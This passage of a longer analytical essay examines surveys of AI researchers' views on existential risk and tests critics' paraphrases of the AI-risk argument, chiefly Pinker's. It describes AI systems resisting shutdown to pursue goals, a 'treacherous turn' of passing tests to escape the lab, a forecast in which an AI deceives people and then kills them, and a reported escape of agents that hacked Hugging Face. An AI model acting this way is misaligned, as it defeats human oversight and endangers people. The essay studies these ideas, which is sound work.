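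Without Russell, Pinker's list still has the other names. But no list can show that "most AI researchers" dismiss the threat, as he claimed in the email, because a list leaves out everyone on the other side. Dafoe and Russell have their own list, which includes Alan Turing, Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky. Pinker also cited a survey, which could support a claim about "most" researchers if it included the right question.

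Very small polls have the same weakness as lists. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald answers "they don't" based on ten AI specialists' replies to a question on a website. Six of them chose "unlikely", two "extremely unlikely", one "likely" and one "near certain". Ten volunteers cannot represent a field, and someone who calls a catastrophe unlikely may still think it worth preventing.

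Torres made a worse claim of this type in a comment under Pinker's email. Torres reported speaking to "many, many experts" and said "virtually all" of them agreed that the chapter was among the sloppiest scholarship they had seen. Torres didn't name the experts, say how many there were, or say what they were asked, so nobody can check the claim.

### Oren Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review in September 2016. Dafoe and Russell give its title as "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to its subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believe AI is a threat to humanity.

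*Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), by AI Impacts, a research group that runs its own surveys, describes what Etzioni asked. In March 2016 the AI society AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long records of important work. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and continued, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 Fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose "never".

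Etzioni was replying to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which drew on a survey Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. They polled four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field, who are the group closest to Etzioni's Fellows. They asked when a machine would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In a separate question, they told respondents to assume that such a machine would eventually exist and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

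| | Etzioni's Fellows | Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 80 of 193 (41%) | 29 of 100 (29%) |
| Timing | Superintelligence in more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI: 2050 |
| Harm | No question | Average probability of "on balance bad": 13%; of existential catastrophe: 8% |

Etzioni's argument has three steps:

1. Most of the Fellows think that superintelligence is more than 25 years away.
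2. Anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
3. Therefore few of them think that AI is a threat to humanity.

The first step reports the data correctly, and the second is a choice of words. The third follows only if nobody considers something beyond the horizon a threat, and Etzioni did not ask the Fellows whether they considered it one.

At least one Fellow, Russell, did. He answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni's reasoning counted a worried man as evidence that experts were not worried. The same reasoning would miscount Bostrom, who wrote that the dates in his own survey put too little weight on late arrival. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) provides two more examples, since its writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did and still wanted work on the risk to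 start.

Half of the most-cited authors also thought human-level AI would not have a 50 per cent chance of arriving until 2050 or later, some 37 years ahead, with superintelligence later still. Yet on average they gave a 21 per cent chance to bad outcomes, including 8 per cent to an existential catastrophe. Inferring their views from their dates alone, as Etzioni's reasoning does, would have wrongly suggested that they saw no threat.

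Of the four answers, only "never" comes close to supporting his headline, because someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist has no reason to fear it. A quarter of the respondents, about 20 people, gave that answer. An accurate headline would have been "Most AI experts think superintelligence is decades away", which would have corrected anyone who thought it was imminent.

A defender of Etzioni could supply the missing premise that a distant danger can wait. Etzioni later argued something like this himself. According to notes in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he proposed "canaries", such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, whose arrival would warn us that general AI was coming. If the canaries give enough notice, there is little point in worrying now. The World Economic Forum piece disagrees, arguing that making general AI safe would probably take several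 decades of research. The two sides therefore differ over whether preparation would take longer than the warning allows, which a poll about dates doesn't measure.

Dafoe and Russell made most of these objections at the time. They quoted Bostrom's statement that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is near. They compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years off. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, they also found that the two surveys agreed on timing, and they backed this finding with a longer analysis.

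Their rebuttal has weak points too. They called Etzioni's survey "inferior". Its question was, but its sample wasn't, since he had nearly three times as many senior respondents and a higher response rate. They wrote that Bostrom "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers" without mentioning that 29 replied. Their strongest figure, that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad result, combines "on balance bad" outcomes with existential catastrophe.

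Readers should be equally careful with Müller and Bostrom's own summary, that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. It averages all four groups, and 115 of the 170 replies came from the two conference groups, whose members had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised. Those two groups put the chance of existential catastrophe at 18 and 24 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the Greek association and 8 per cent for the most-cited authors.

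Etzioni's published response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly and short. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted his apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said his article's key point was that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, and that he had offered "unique data on this topic". He did not explain how answers about dates could be data about the danger of AI. He wrote that the remaining differences were over details and that "time will tell".

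### Projects to build general AI

Some claims about experts concern what they are doing. Pinker said there were no projects to build general AI, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, counted 45 such projects.

A single example disproves a claim that no such experts exist, and Müller and Bostrom's paper would have been enough to raise doubts. One of the conferences they polled, held in Oxford in 2012, was devoted to artificial general intelligence and drew more than 100 people. They describe the attendees as committed to the view that AI research should return to that goal, and add that the vast majority did technical work.

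The error matters because the AI argument begins with "if people build such systems", so a reader who believes that nobody is trying can ignore the rest. Pinker could safely have made a weaker claim, since Müller and Bostrom wrote that only a "small minority" wanted to pursue general AI directly. He could also have said that no project was close to success, which Baum's count does not refute. A stricter definition of a project might reduce that count of 45, but Pinker's statement would be true only if it reduced the count to zero.

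### "Half of AI researchers"

People who warn about AI risk also often cite the statistic that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. It comes from AI Impacts surveys led by Katja Grace. After the 2023 round, VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that "roughly half" of respondents saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of "human extinction or severe disempowerment", but the popular version mentions only extinction.

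The full wording was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but it is not extinction. A respondent who thought disempowerment fairly likely and extinction almost impossible could honestly have answered 10 per cent. A fair summary of the question would therefore say "existential catastrophe" rather than "extinction".

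"Half" was also at the top of the range in 2023. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the study as finding that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave a probability above 10 per cent. On another question, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent probability to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. AI Impacts summarised the share as "a third to a half".

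IFLScience then made a mistake in the reassuring direction by calling 5 per cent the "mean" answer. It was the median, the middle answer when all are ranked. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the 1,321 researchers who answered the general version. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high answers. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, so neither figure describes a consensus. Writers can quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to calm them, so a reader should check which one a writer has used.

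About 95 per cent or more of respondents answered some question that mentioned extinction, although critics have complained that only a handful did. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that this impression arises because each respondent received one of three similar versions of the question at random, and in 2023 only about a quarter saw the version limited to the next hundred years. A smaller group gives a less precise estimate, but random assignment does not bias the answers either way.

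A more reasonable worry is who replied. The 2023 survey had a 15 per cent response rate, and people who fear AI might have been keener to take part. Grace's invitation therefore described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the result, though Grace is defending her own survey, and nobody knows what the other 85 per cent would have answered.

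Another complaint, made in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is about framing, and it has some merit. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest survey, mentions a different study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. As Portfolio points out, this does not contradict AI Impacts, since someone can put the risk at 5 per cent and still worry more about other things. But "3 per cent of researchers fear extinction" would be as misleading as the statistic cited by those who warn of extinction.

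### Expert opinion in 2026

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them. The respondents answered in December 2024, so the results predate AI developments in 2025 and 2026. People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at those venues.

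The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than the date in the 2023 survey. For automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. It is unclear why two such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart. Both dates are real results, though critics may quote only the later one and people warning of the risk only the earlier one.

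The median answer to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Across the three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25. The "half" in the warners' statistic is therefore now about right for the people who replied, but "extinction" is still wrong because the question also covered disempowerment.

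When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent of respondents chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace, so the answers don't amount to support for slowing down either. More of them were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83 per cent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent).

Other recent surveys defined disaster differently. *Bloomberg* columns and similar pieces often cite the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. In late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* article, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Killing that many people, about 800 million, would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. Some of the panel's forecasts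 are also conditional. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, the 25 per cent chance that two more large democracies slide into authoritarianism by 2040 applies only if AI progress is rapid.

The institute itself has had to correct a report of its results. It asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. It first presented this figure as the probability of that scenario, but restored the original wording after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement.

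*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts conducted in late 2025, uses the lowest threshold for "catastrophic". Its examples of catastrophic outcomes are more than a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 per cent probability of such outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites the study and gives the thresholds, but under that headline a hurried reader could easily mistake the 10 per cent for the chance that humanity ends.

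The same article reports Geoffrey Hinton as saying that there "is" a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes more of what he told the BBC. He called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" and also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." NDTV left out the second remark.

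Individual estimates differ in their time spans and assumptions as well as their size. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, such a probability is uninformative without its time span and assumptions.

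Asking a chatbot what experts think can hide how much they disagree. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers. Kauk suspects that the models are partly repeating published polls, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

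## Checking a paraphrase against the argument's premises

Critics of the argument that AI could destroy humanity usually restate it in a sentence or two of their own, rather than quoting it, and then answer the restatement. A reader can't check a paraphrase by searching for its exact words, so they have to compare its claims with the argument's premises. This is easier than it sounds because the argument has only a few premises and critics tend to get the same ones wrong. Five paraphrases recur: that the machine is malicious, that it is conscious, that it leads a robot uprising, that it is stupid and has only one goal, and that it is all-powerful.

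Steven Pinker has used several of them since 2014, and his critics have replied at every stage. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about part of this, which shows why a paraphrase needs a date.

### How to match a paraphrase to premises

1. Split the paraphrase into single claims. One sentence may hold three.
2. Put each claim beside the nearest premise in the original text or, if the critic names nobody, in Grace's outline.
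3. Mark the claim "faithful" if it keeps the premise and its hedges, "altered" if it changes the premise's strength, timing or reasons, and "invented" if no premise resembles it.
4. Go through the premises in turn and mark as "missing" any that the critic left out.
5. Correct the paraphrase and see whether the critic's objection still works.

The fourth step is easy to forget because nothing in the critic's text prompts it. Omitting a premise is a fault only if the critic's objection depends on the omission.

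Pinker's first well-known comment on the subject receives all four marks. It appeared in 2014 on the website Edge, in a discussion of "The Myth of AI" by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier.

| Pinker in 2014 | Nearest premise | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" | None | Invented |
| Why would intelligent robots want to take over the world? | A system may seek power as a means to some other goal | Altered |
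| "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" | Intelligence and goals can vary independently | Faithful |
| (no matching claim) | Most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off | Missing |

In the third row, Pinker offers as an objection a claim that Bostrom treats as a premise. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom calls it the "orthogonality thesis", meaning that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's conclusion that a brilliant machine need not be kind and Pinker's conclusion that it need not be cruel both follow from this thesis. Whether a machine that is neither kind nor cruel would be dangerous depends on the premise in the last row, which Pinker left out.

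### Malice and the urge to dominate

That premise goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He imagined a robot built only to play chess, with no greed or survival instinct programmed in. It can't play if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its game, so it has a reason to get some, and it may take other people's unless its designers have given it a reason to care about property rights. Omohundro expected such behaviour "without special precautions", so he was not claiming that it was unavoidable.

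Bostrom generalized the idea by separating final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. In Russell's version in *Human Compatible*, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Neither robot hates anyone or enjoys power. Pinker also pointed out in 2014 that human tyrants are products of natural selection acting on one species of primate, and that intelligent systems need not resemble them. This is a good reply to anyone who expects computers to behave like Genghis Khan, but it doesn't answer Omohundro's argument about the chess robot.

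The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom made this objection in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. In October 2017 he sat on a panel with Pinker in Brussels and explained the difference between final and instrumental goals. By his account, Pinker then made a claim that Haggstrom had answered minutes earlier. Only Haggstrom has given this account, but Pinker's wording hardly changed afterwards. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published an essay by Pinker and his own response on his blog, as *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Readers on the Alignment Forum picked out a line in which Pinker objected to "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". One reader of the debate suggested charitably that Pinker might never have come across instrumental goals, but if Haggstrom remembers the panel correctly, Pinker had heard them explained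 there five years earlier.

The journalist Jesse Singal gives a short, accurate paraphrase in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, where he writes that people who warn about AI have long argued that a machine needs no malice to kill us. Just before this, he describes a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. The incident shows that software can, without any hatred, do damage its makers never intended, but not that it could end humanity, a claim Singal presents as very controversial.

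Even without the malice, Pinker still has a good objection, which is that a system can have a reason to do something and not do it. Omohundro's robot will seize computers only if it plans beyond the chessboard, understands that computers would help, has some way to get them and has no other goal that outweighs the gain. The chess program on a phone plans many moves ahead, but only within the game. A critic can argue that useful AI systems will stay more like the phone program, or that Omohundro's special precautions will be easy to take. Pinker was close to this argument in 2014, because if goals do not come with intelligence, they have to come from somewhere else, and engineers may be able to choose good ones.

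### Consciousness

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* gives a recent and unusually careful version of the second paraphrase. It criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essayist concedes that Yudkowsky has "never been a hype-man for the imminent awakening of the machines" but thinks that much of the book's argument makes sense only if the machines awaken.

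The essayist's historical claim is wrong about the best-known warners. The essayist believes that in the past two years or so, the more excited people in the AI debate have retreated from predicting that AI systems would develop malign intentions to insisting that it doesn't matter whether the systems have intentions at all. That would be a motte-and-bailey, but neither Yudkowsky nor Russell had earlier predicted malice. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Russell, in the same Edge discussion as Pinker in 2014, said that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions.

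The other claim is that the argument depends on consciousness, even if its defenders say otherwise. This is an objection rather than a straw man, because the Hinternet's essayist doesn't claim that Yudkowsky and Soares assert it. The objection therefore requires its own argument, which the essayist draws from their discussion of Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to settle whether Stockfish "wants" to win and tell the reader, "That's between you and your dictionary." The essayist answers that wanting affects what a system will do next, so a prediction can't leave it out.

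The chess program Stockfish gives some support both to people who warn about AI risk and to their critics. It beats people whether or not it wants to, so a system doesn't need an inner life to be a dangerous opponent. But Stockfish pursues its aim only within a chess game, and the argument for AI risk is about systems that pursue their aims in whatever situation they find themselves in, so people making that argument need a better example. A critic could argue that only a conscious being has aims of that kind, but would then have to explain what consciousness adds to behaviour and why a machine couldn't get the same behaviour some other way.

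### The robot uprising

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker mentioned the nickname "Robopocalypse" and noted that people usually illustrate it with stills from the *Terminator* films. *Superintelligence*, Idle Words' 2016 talk in Zagreb, called the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope".

The word "uprising" adds three things to the argument: robot bodies, servants with a grievance, and open war. Critics invented the grievance. Open war changes the argument, because Bostrom's machine prepares in secret and reveals itself only when resistance has become useless, and on Grace's gradual route there may never be a battle. The robots have some basis in the warnings themselves. Bostrom's book briefly describes swarms of mosquito-like killing machines, and the forecast *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, ends in one version with drones hunting down the last survivors. People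 who include such scenes in their warnings have less reason to object when film stills of robots accompany the argument.

"Takes over the world", on the other hand, is faithful, since some people who warn of the risk do predict exactly that. Resembling a film plot is not evidence against a prediction, because films have also depicted pandemics, which do happen. The Zagreb speaker seems to have understood this. In his next sentence he said that enough people take the scenario seriously "that we have to take *them* seriously", and he then laid out Bostrom's premises one by one before attacking them. Few critics do this, and it lets an audience see which premise each objection targets.

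Someone who predicts an AI takeover has to explain how the AI gets the factories, electricity, materials and people it needs, since its owners can withhold all of these. In *AI 2027*, people hand them over because the AI has cured most diseases and ended poverty, and everyone trusts it. A critic can reasonably ask why nobody in the story keeps the ability to shut the AI down.

### Doom as the "default outcome"

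The Zagreb speaker also said that Bostrom's book starts from "a set of modest assumptions" and argues that an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable". This paraphrase mentions assumptions, so it doesn't present the argument as a prophecy, but "inevitable" is still stronger than anything in the passage critics usually have in mind.

That passage is in chapter eight, "Is the default outcome doom?" People often drop the question mark when they cite it. Bostrom combines three claims from earlier chapters: the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, its final goals could be quite unlike ours, and nearly any goals would give it reasons to acquire resources. In these he sees "the outlines of an argument" for fearing that "a plausible default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". A page or so later he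 admits there are "some loose ends in this reasoning".

"Default" is used here as in computing, for the setting you get if nobody changes it. Omohundro used "drives" similarly, for tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom's next chapters are about how to avoid the default outcome, by limiting what a superintelligence can do or giving it better goals. These chapters would be pointless if he thought catastrophe was certain.

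The paraphrase "Bostrom says AI will destroy us by default" alters the argument, but a writer could repair it by restoring "plausible" and adding "unless people find a way to control it". The shorter version, "Bostrom says AI will destroy us", leaves out the condition that the second half of the book depends on.

Readers who come away frightened haven't misread Bostrom, though. He writes that the outcome "could easily" be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct, and most of the chapter explains why obvious safeguards might fail. A critic can fairly say that he is pessimistic about the default outcome and vague about how likely people are to avoid it. The word "default" doesn't specify a probability, so a reader could take it to mean anything from 20 to 95 per cent.

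### The paperclip machine

The best-known illustration of AI risk is also the easiest to ridicule. Someone builds an AI to run a factory and gives it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the AI turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. Bostrom introduced the example in 2003 and used it again in *Superintelligence*. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Quillette, 26 September 2026), Pinker still called most doom scenarios "preposterous", "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser that consumes our bodies as raw materials".

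The part about bodies is faithful, since Bostrom did observe that human beings consist of conveniently located atoms. The word "scenario" is misleading, because Bostrom did not expect this to happen. He was illustrating that a harmless-sounding goal can lead to harmful means, and that no level of intelligence would make the machine drop the goal. Paperclips suit the purpose because nobody could think them evil. The example is a simplification, like a frictionless surface in a physics lesson, so objecting that it is unrealistic does little to answer the argument.

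Pinker treats the idea most fully in *Enlightenment Now*, where he argues that such stories refute themselves. He says they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains, yet is "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

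Bostrom had answered both parts four years earlier. On the supposed imbecility, he discussed a machine that is told to make people happy and does so by putting electrodes in their brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he wrote, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant. Pinker's paraphrase replaces this difference in goals with a failure of understanding. On testing, Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak so that it will be let out of the laboratory. A clever system could therefore pass the tests and still be dangerous. Pinker's paraphrase omits this premise, and his objection about testing depends on the omission.

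In January 2019 Pinker made a different argument in an email that Why Evolution Is True published as his answer to Torres. He argued that nobody would build a machine with a single goal. This is a better argument because it is about what engineers do, and they do give machines several goals. A self-driving car has to arrive, obey the law, use little fuel and avoid pedestrians. Pinker had already written in the 2018 book that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals.

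But the original argument doesn't need a single goal, as Russell had explained in the 2014 Edge discussion. Suppose the state of the world depends on *n* quantities, and a machine's objective mentions only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*. The machine will often push an unmentioned quantity to an extreme if doing so advances its objective even slightly. For example, an AI managing a chemical plant might have two goals, raising output and cutting costs, neither of which mentions the river. If each litre of waste dumped in the river saves a penny, the AI will dump all of it and kill the fish, even while balancing its two goals perfectly. Adding worker safety as a third goal would help the workers, but the AI would still have no reason to protect the fish.

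The danger therefore comes from what the list of goals leaves out, and a longer list reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A modest goal doesn't guarantee safety either. Bostrom considered an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep acquiring equipment to check.

IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on Pinker's letter, describes the example as presupposing an AI that frantically pursues one goal. That is accurate, but a reader who takes it as an account of the whole argument will think that adding a second goal solves the problem.

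The objection that has gained the most ground since 2014 is about how people now build these systems. In Bostrom's examples, a programmer writes down a goal. Developers of today's language models instead train the model on a vast amount of human writing and then on examples of behaviour that people prefer. The result usually interprets requests sensibly; a model asked for a cheap dinner won't suggest stealing. If a system can learn what people mean, perhaps it can also learn to act on it, and developers may never write a list of goals with a fatal gap. People who warn about the risk reply that training rewards a system for looking helpful to those who assess it, and that such a system may not be helpful when nobody is checking. The evidence on this is mixed, and the paperclip thought experiment can't settle it.

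### Intelligence as unlimited power

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker accused people who warn about AI of treating intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency", a miraculous elixir that can solve any problem. Richard Hanania published an email exchange with him on the same theme in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) is a Quillette article about an OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare portal. Its subtitle blames the AI companies' "fixation on a coming machine god".

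Bostrom's definition is much more modest, since it requires only that a superintelligence far exceed people. A mind could meet that definition and still fail at most of what it tried, just as people do even though they greatly exceed chickens. Bostrom's claim about power is also comparative. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* quotes him telling NPR in 2015 that machines cleverer than us "also could be very powerful relative to us". His example was gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. Humans are not all-knowing or all-powerful, and most are not hostile to gorillas.

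"Boundless" and "god" therefore alter the argument. Korman's subtitle would lose little without the phrase, since a break-in at a Medicare portal is worrying whether or not anyone expects a god.

The writer of Notes from the Circus complains about podcast guests who treat intelligence as "a quantity we can pour into a vessel until it becomes our master". They move from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", without defending any of the steps. The complaint is fair to the guests. The writer also reports Bostrom's definition of intelligence accurately, as roughly the capacity to find means to an end, and doesn't attribute the guests' view to him. But the writer then asks which capacities would give a machine power over people who opposed it, without addressing the six Bostrom lists in *Superintelligence*. These include strategic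 planning, hacking, social manipulation and technological research, and Bostrom describes what a system that excelled at each could do. A critic may find the list fanciful, but answering it would have meant engaging with a stronger argument than the podcast guests made.

The exaggerated wording hides a serious objection. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is limited by its knowledge, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Thinking faster doesn't make a bacterial culture grow faster or a drug trial finish early. In many fields, extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, as Hanania argued in the article that started the email exchange. If so, a superintelligence might give superb advice but have no quick way to defeat eight billion people. People who warn of existential risk have to answer this objection separately for each field. Their case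 is stronger in hacking, where experiments take milliseconds, than in biology.

### Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026

This objection was central to a public quarrel in autumn 2026. On 20 September the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who thinks AI may well destroy humanity, challenged Pinker on X to a debate. Pinker declined in the September letter, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any offence he had given and said that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person.

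Anyone who cites Pinker now should start from that letter, because the 2018 book may no longer give his views. The letter's subtitle begins, "The dangers of AI are real". IT之家, following an account in the technology publication The Decoder, reports that Pinker admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks, and AI agents that operate without enough constraint. His remedy is careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, and he thinks talk of doomsday gets in the way of it.

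This is a real change from 2018, when Pinker wrote that bioterrorism might be "another phantom menace". The admission about recklessness also weakens his 2018 objection, which assumed that people clever enough to build a powerful AI would be careful enough to test it properly. He can still argue that reckless releases cause ordinary accidents and not extinction, but he can no longer rely so heavily on engineers being careful. The two concessions have reached English readers of the Chinese report at third hand, so Pinker's exact words should be quoted from the letter.

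Alexander answered the letter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He said he would take Pinker's four arguments in order, and he began by quoting the first at length, which is good practice because readers can compare his answer with it. In that passage, Pinker says that doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He also says that any intelligent system is good at only some problems and depends on observation and experiment.

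Alexander replies that his argument does not require omniscience. He claims only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that machines will at some point surpass us. This shows that Pinker's paraphrase does not fit his argument. He adds that abilities tend to rise together in both animals and AI systems, and says a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also deals fairly with the point that a system can be good at some problems and not others. He accepts that AI is uneven now, but expects that with enough improvement even its weakest abilities will overtake ours.

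Alexander's account of Pinker gets looser as he goes on. He describes Pinker's philosophical case as the view that intelligence is "too slippery and conflationary" a concept to use. But in the quoted passage Pinker said only that intelligence has limits, and Alexander himself notes that Pinker has defended the idea of general intelligence in humans. Alexander then cites a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that machines can never be larger than people because size has several dimensions. The spoof is a funny reply to someone who denies that minds can be ranked. Alexander calls it "the exact argument you are using here", but that is true of only part of what Pinker wrote. The spoof doesn't answer his point about limits, because one mind could be more intelligent than another and still be unable to do some things.

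The dependence on observation and experiment needs a separate answer because benchmark scores are irrelevant to it. For example, a model with top scores on every benchmark could still have to wait for bacteria to grow in an experiment.

Alexander's version of Pinker's record also needs correcting. He writes that at each stage of GPT's development Pinker seemed to think it "implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it was already". His evidence includes a statement from 2023: "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Someone can doubt that and still expect steady improvement every year. The word "seem" softens Alexander's claim, and he is right that Pinker's expectations were too low, since Pinker has admitted that he underestimated these systems. But the 2023 statement doesn't show that they were as low as Alexander suggests.

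So Alexander quotes the first argument fairly, refutes the part about omniscience and then summarises the rest of it as weaker than it was. This verdict covers only one of the four arguments. Alexander's conclusion is also narrower than the heated exchange suggests. Even if machines do surpass us in every ability, concluding that they will cause our extinction requires further premises about their goals, and Pinker has always mainly disputed those.

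Pinker followed up on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In that forecast's "race" ending, an AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", meaning until people believe its goals match theirs. It enriches the world, finds humans have become "too much of an impediment", and kills them with biological weapons in mid-2030.

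This is a much better target than paperclips. Pinker quotes a real forecast by his opponent, Alexander, names the ending it comes from, and reports Alexander's estimate that the chance of extinction by AI is between one in five and one in three. The quotation also contains the premises that Pinker had left out before. The machine in it understands people well enough to deceive them, passes their tests, and kills them because they are in the way, so it is neither an alpha male nor an imbecile.

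The next lines contain a slip, however. Pinker writes that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but that 2027, then about six weeks away, is the forecasters' "modal (most likely) year". That was their most likely year for the arrival of AI with human-level abilities across the board. In their story the killing comes three years later, as Pinker's own opening quotation shows. Readers could easily conclude that Alexander and his colleagues expected the world to end within about a year. To his credit, Pinker adds that their median dates were "somewhat longer", but those dates are also for the arrival of human-level AI, not for extinction.

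Four days later the podcaster Michael Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduced an interview with Pinker by asking, "Does greater intelligence come with a desire for power?" Shermer's question is close to the one Pinker asked on Edge in 2014. Omohundro could have answered "no" and kept his whole argument, because his chess robot has no desire for power, but power would help it reach its goal of winning at chess.

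## Checking what the warners are said to propose and value

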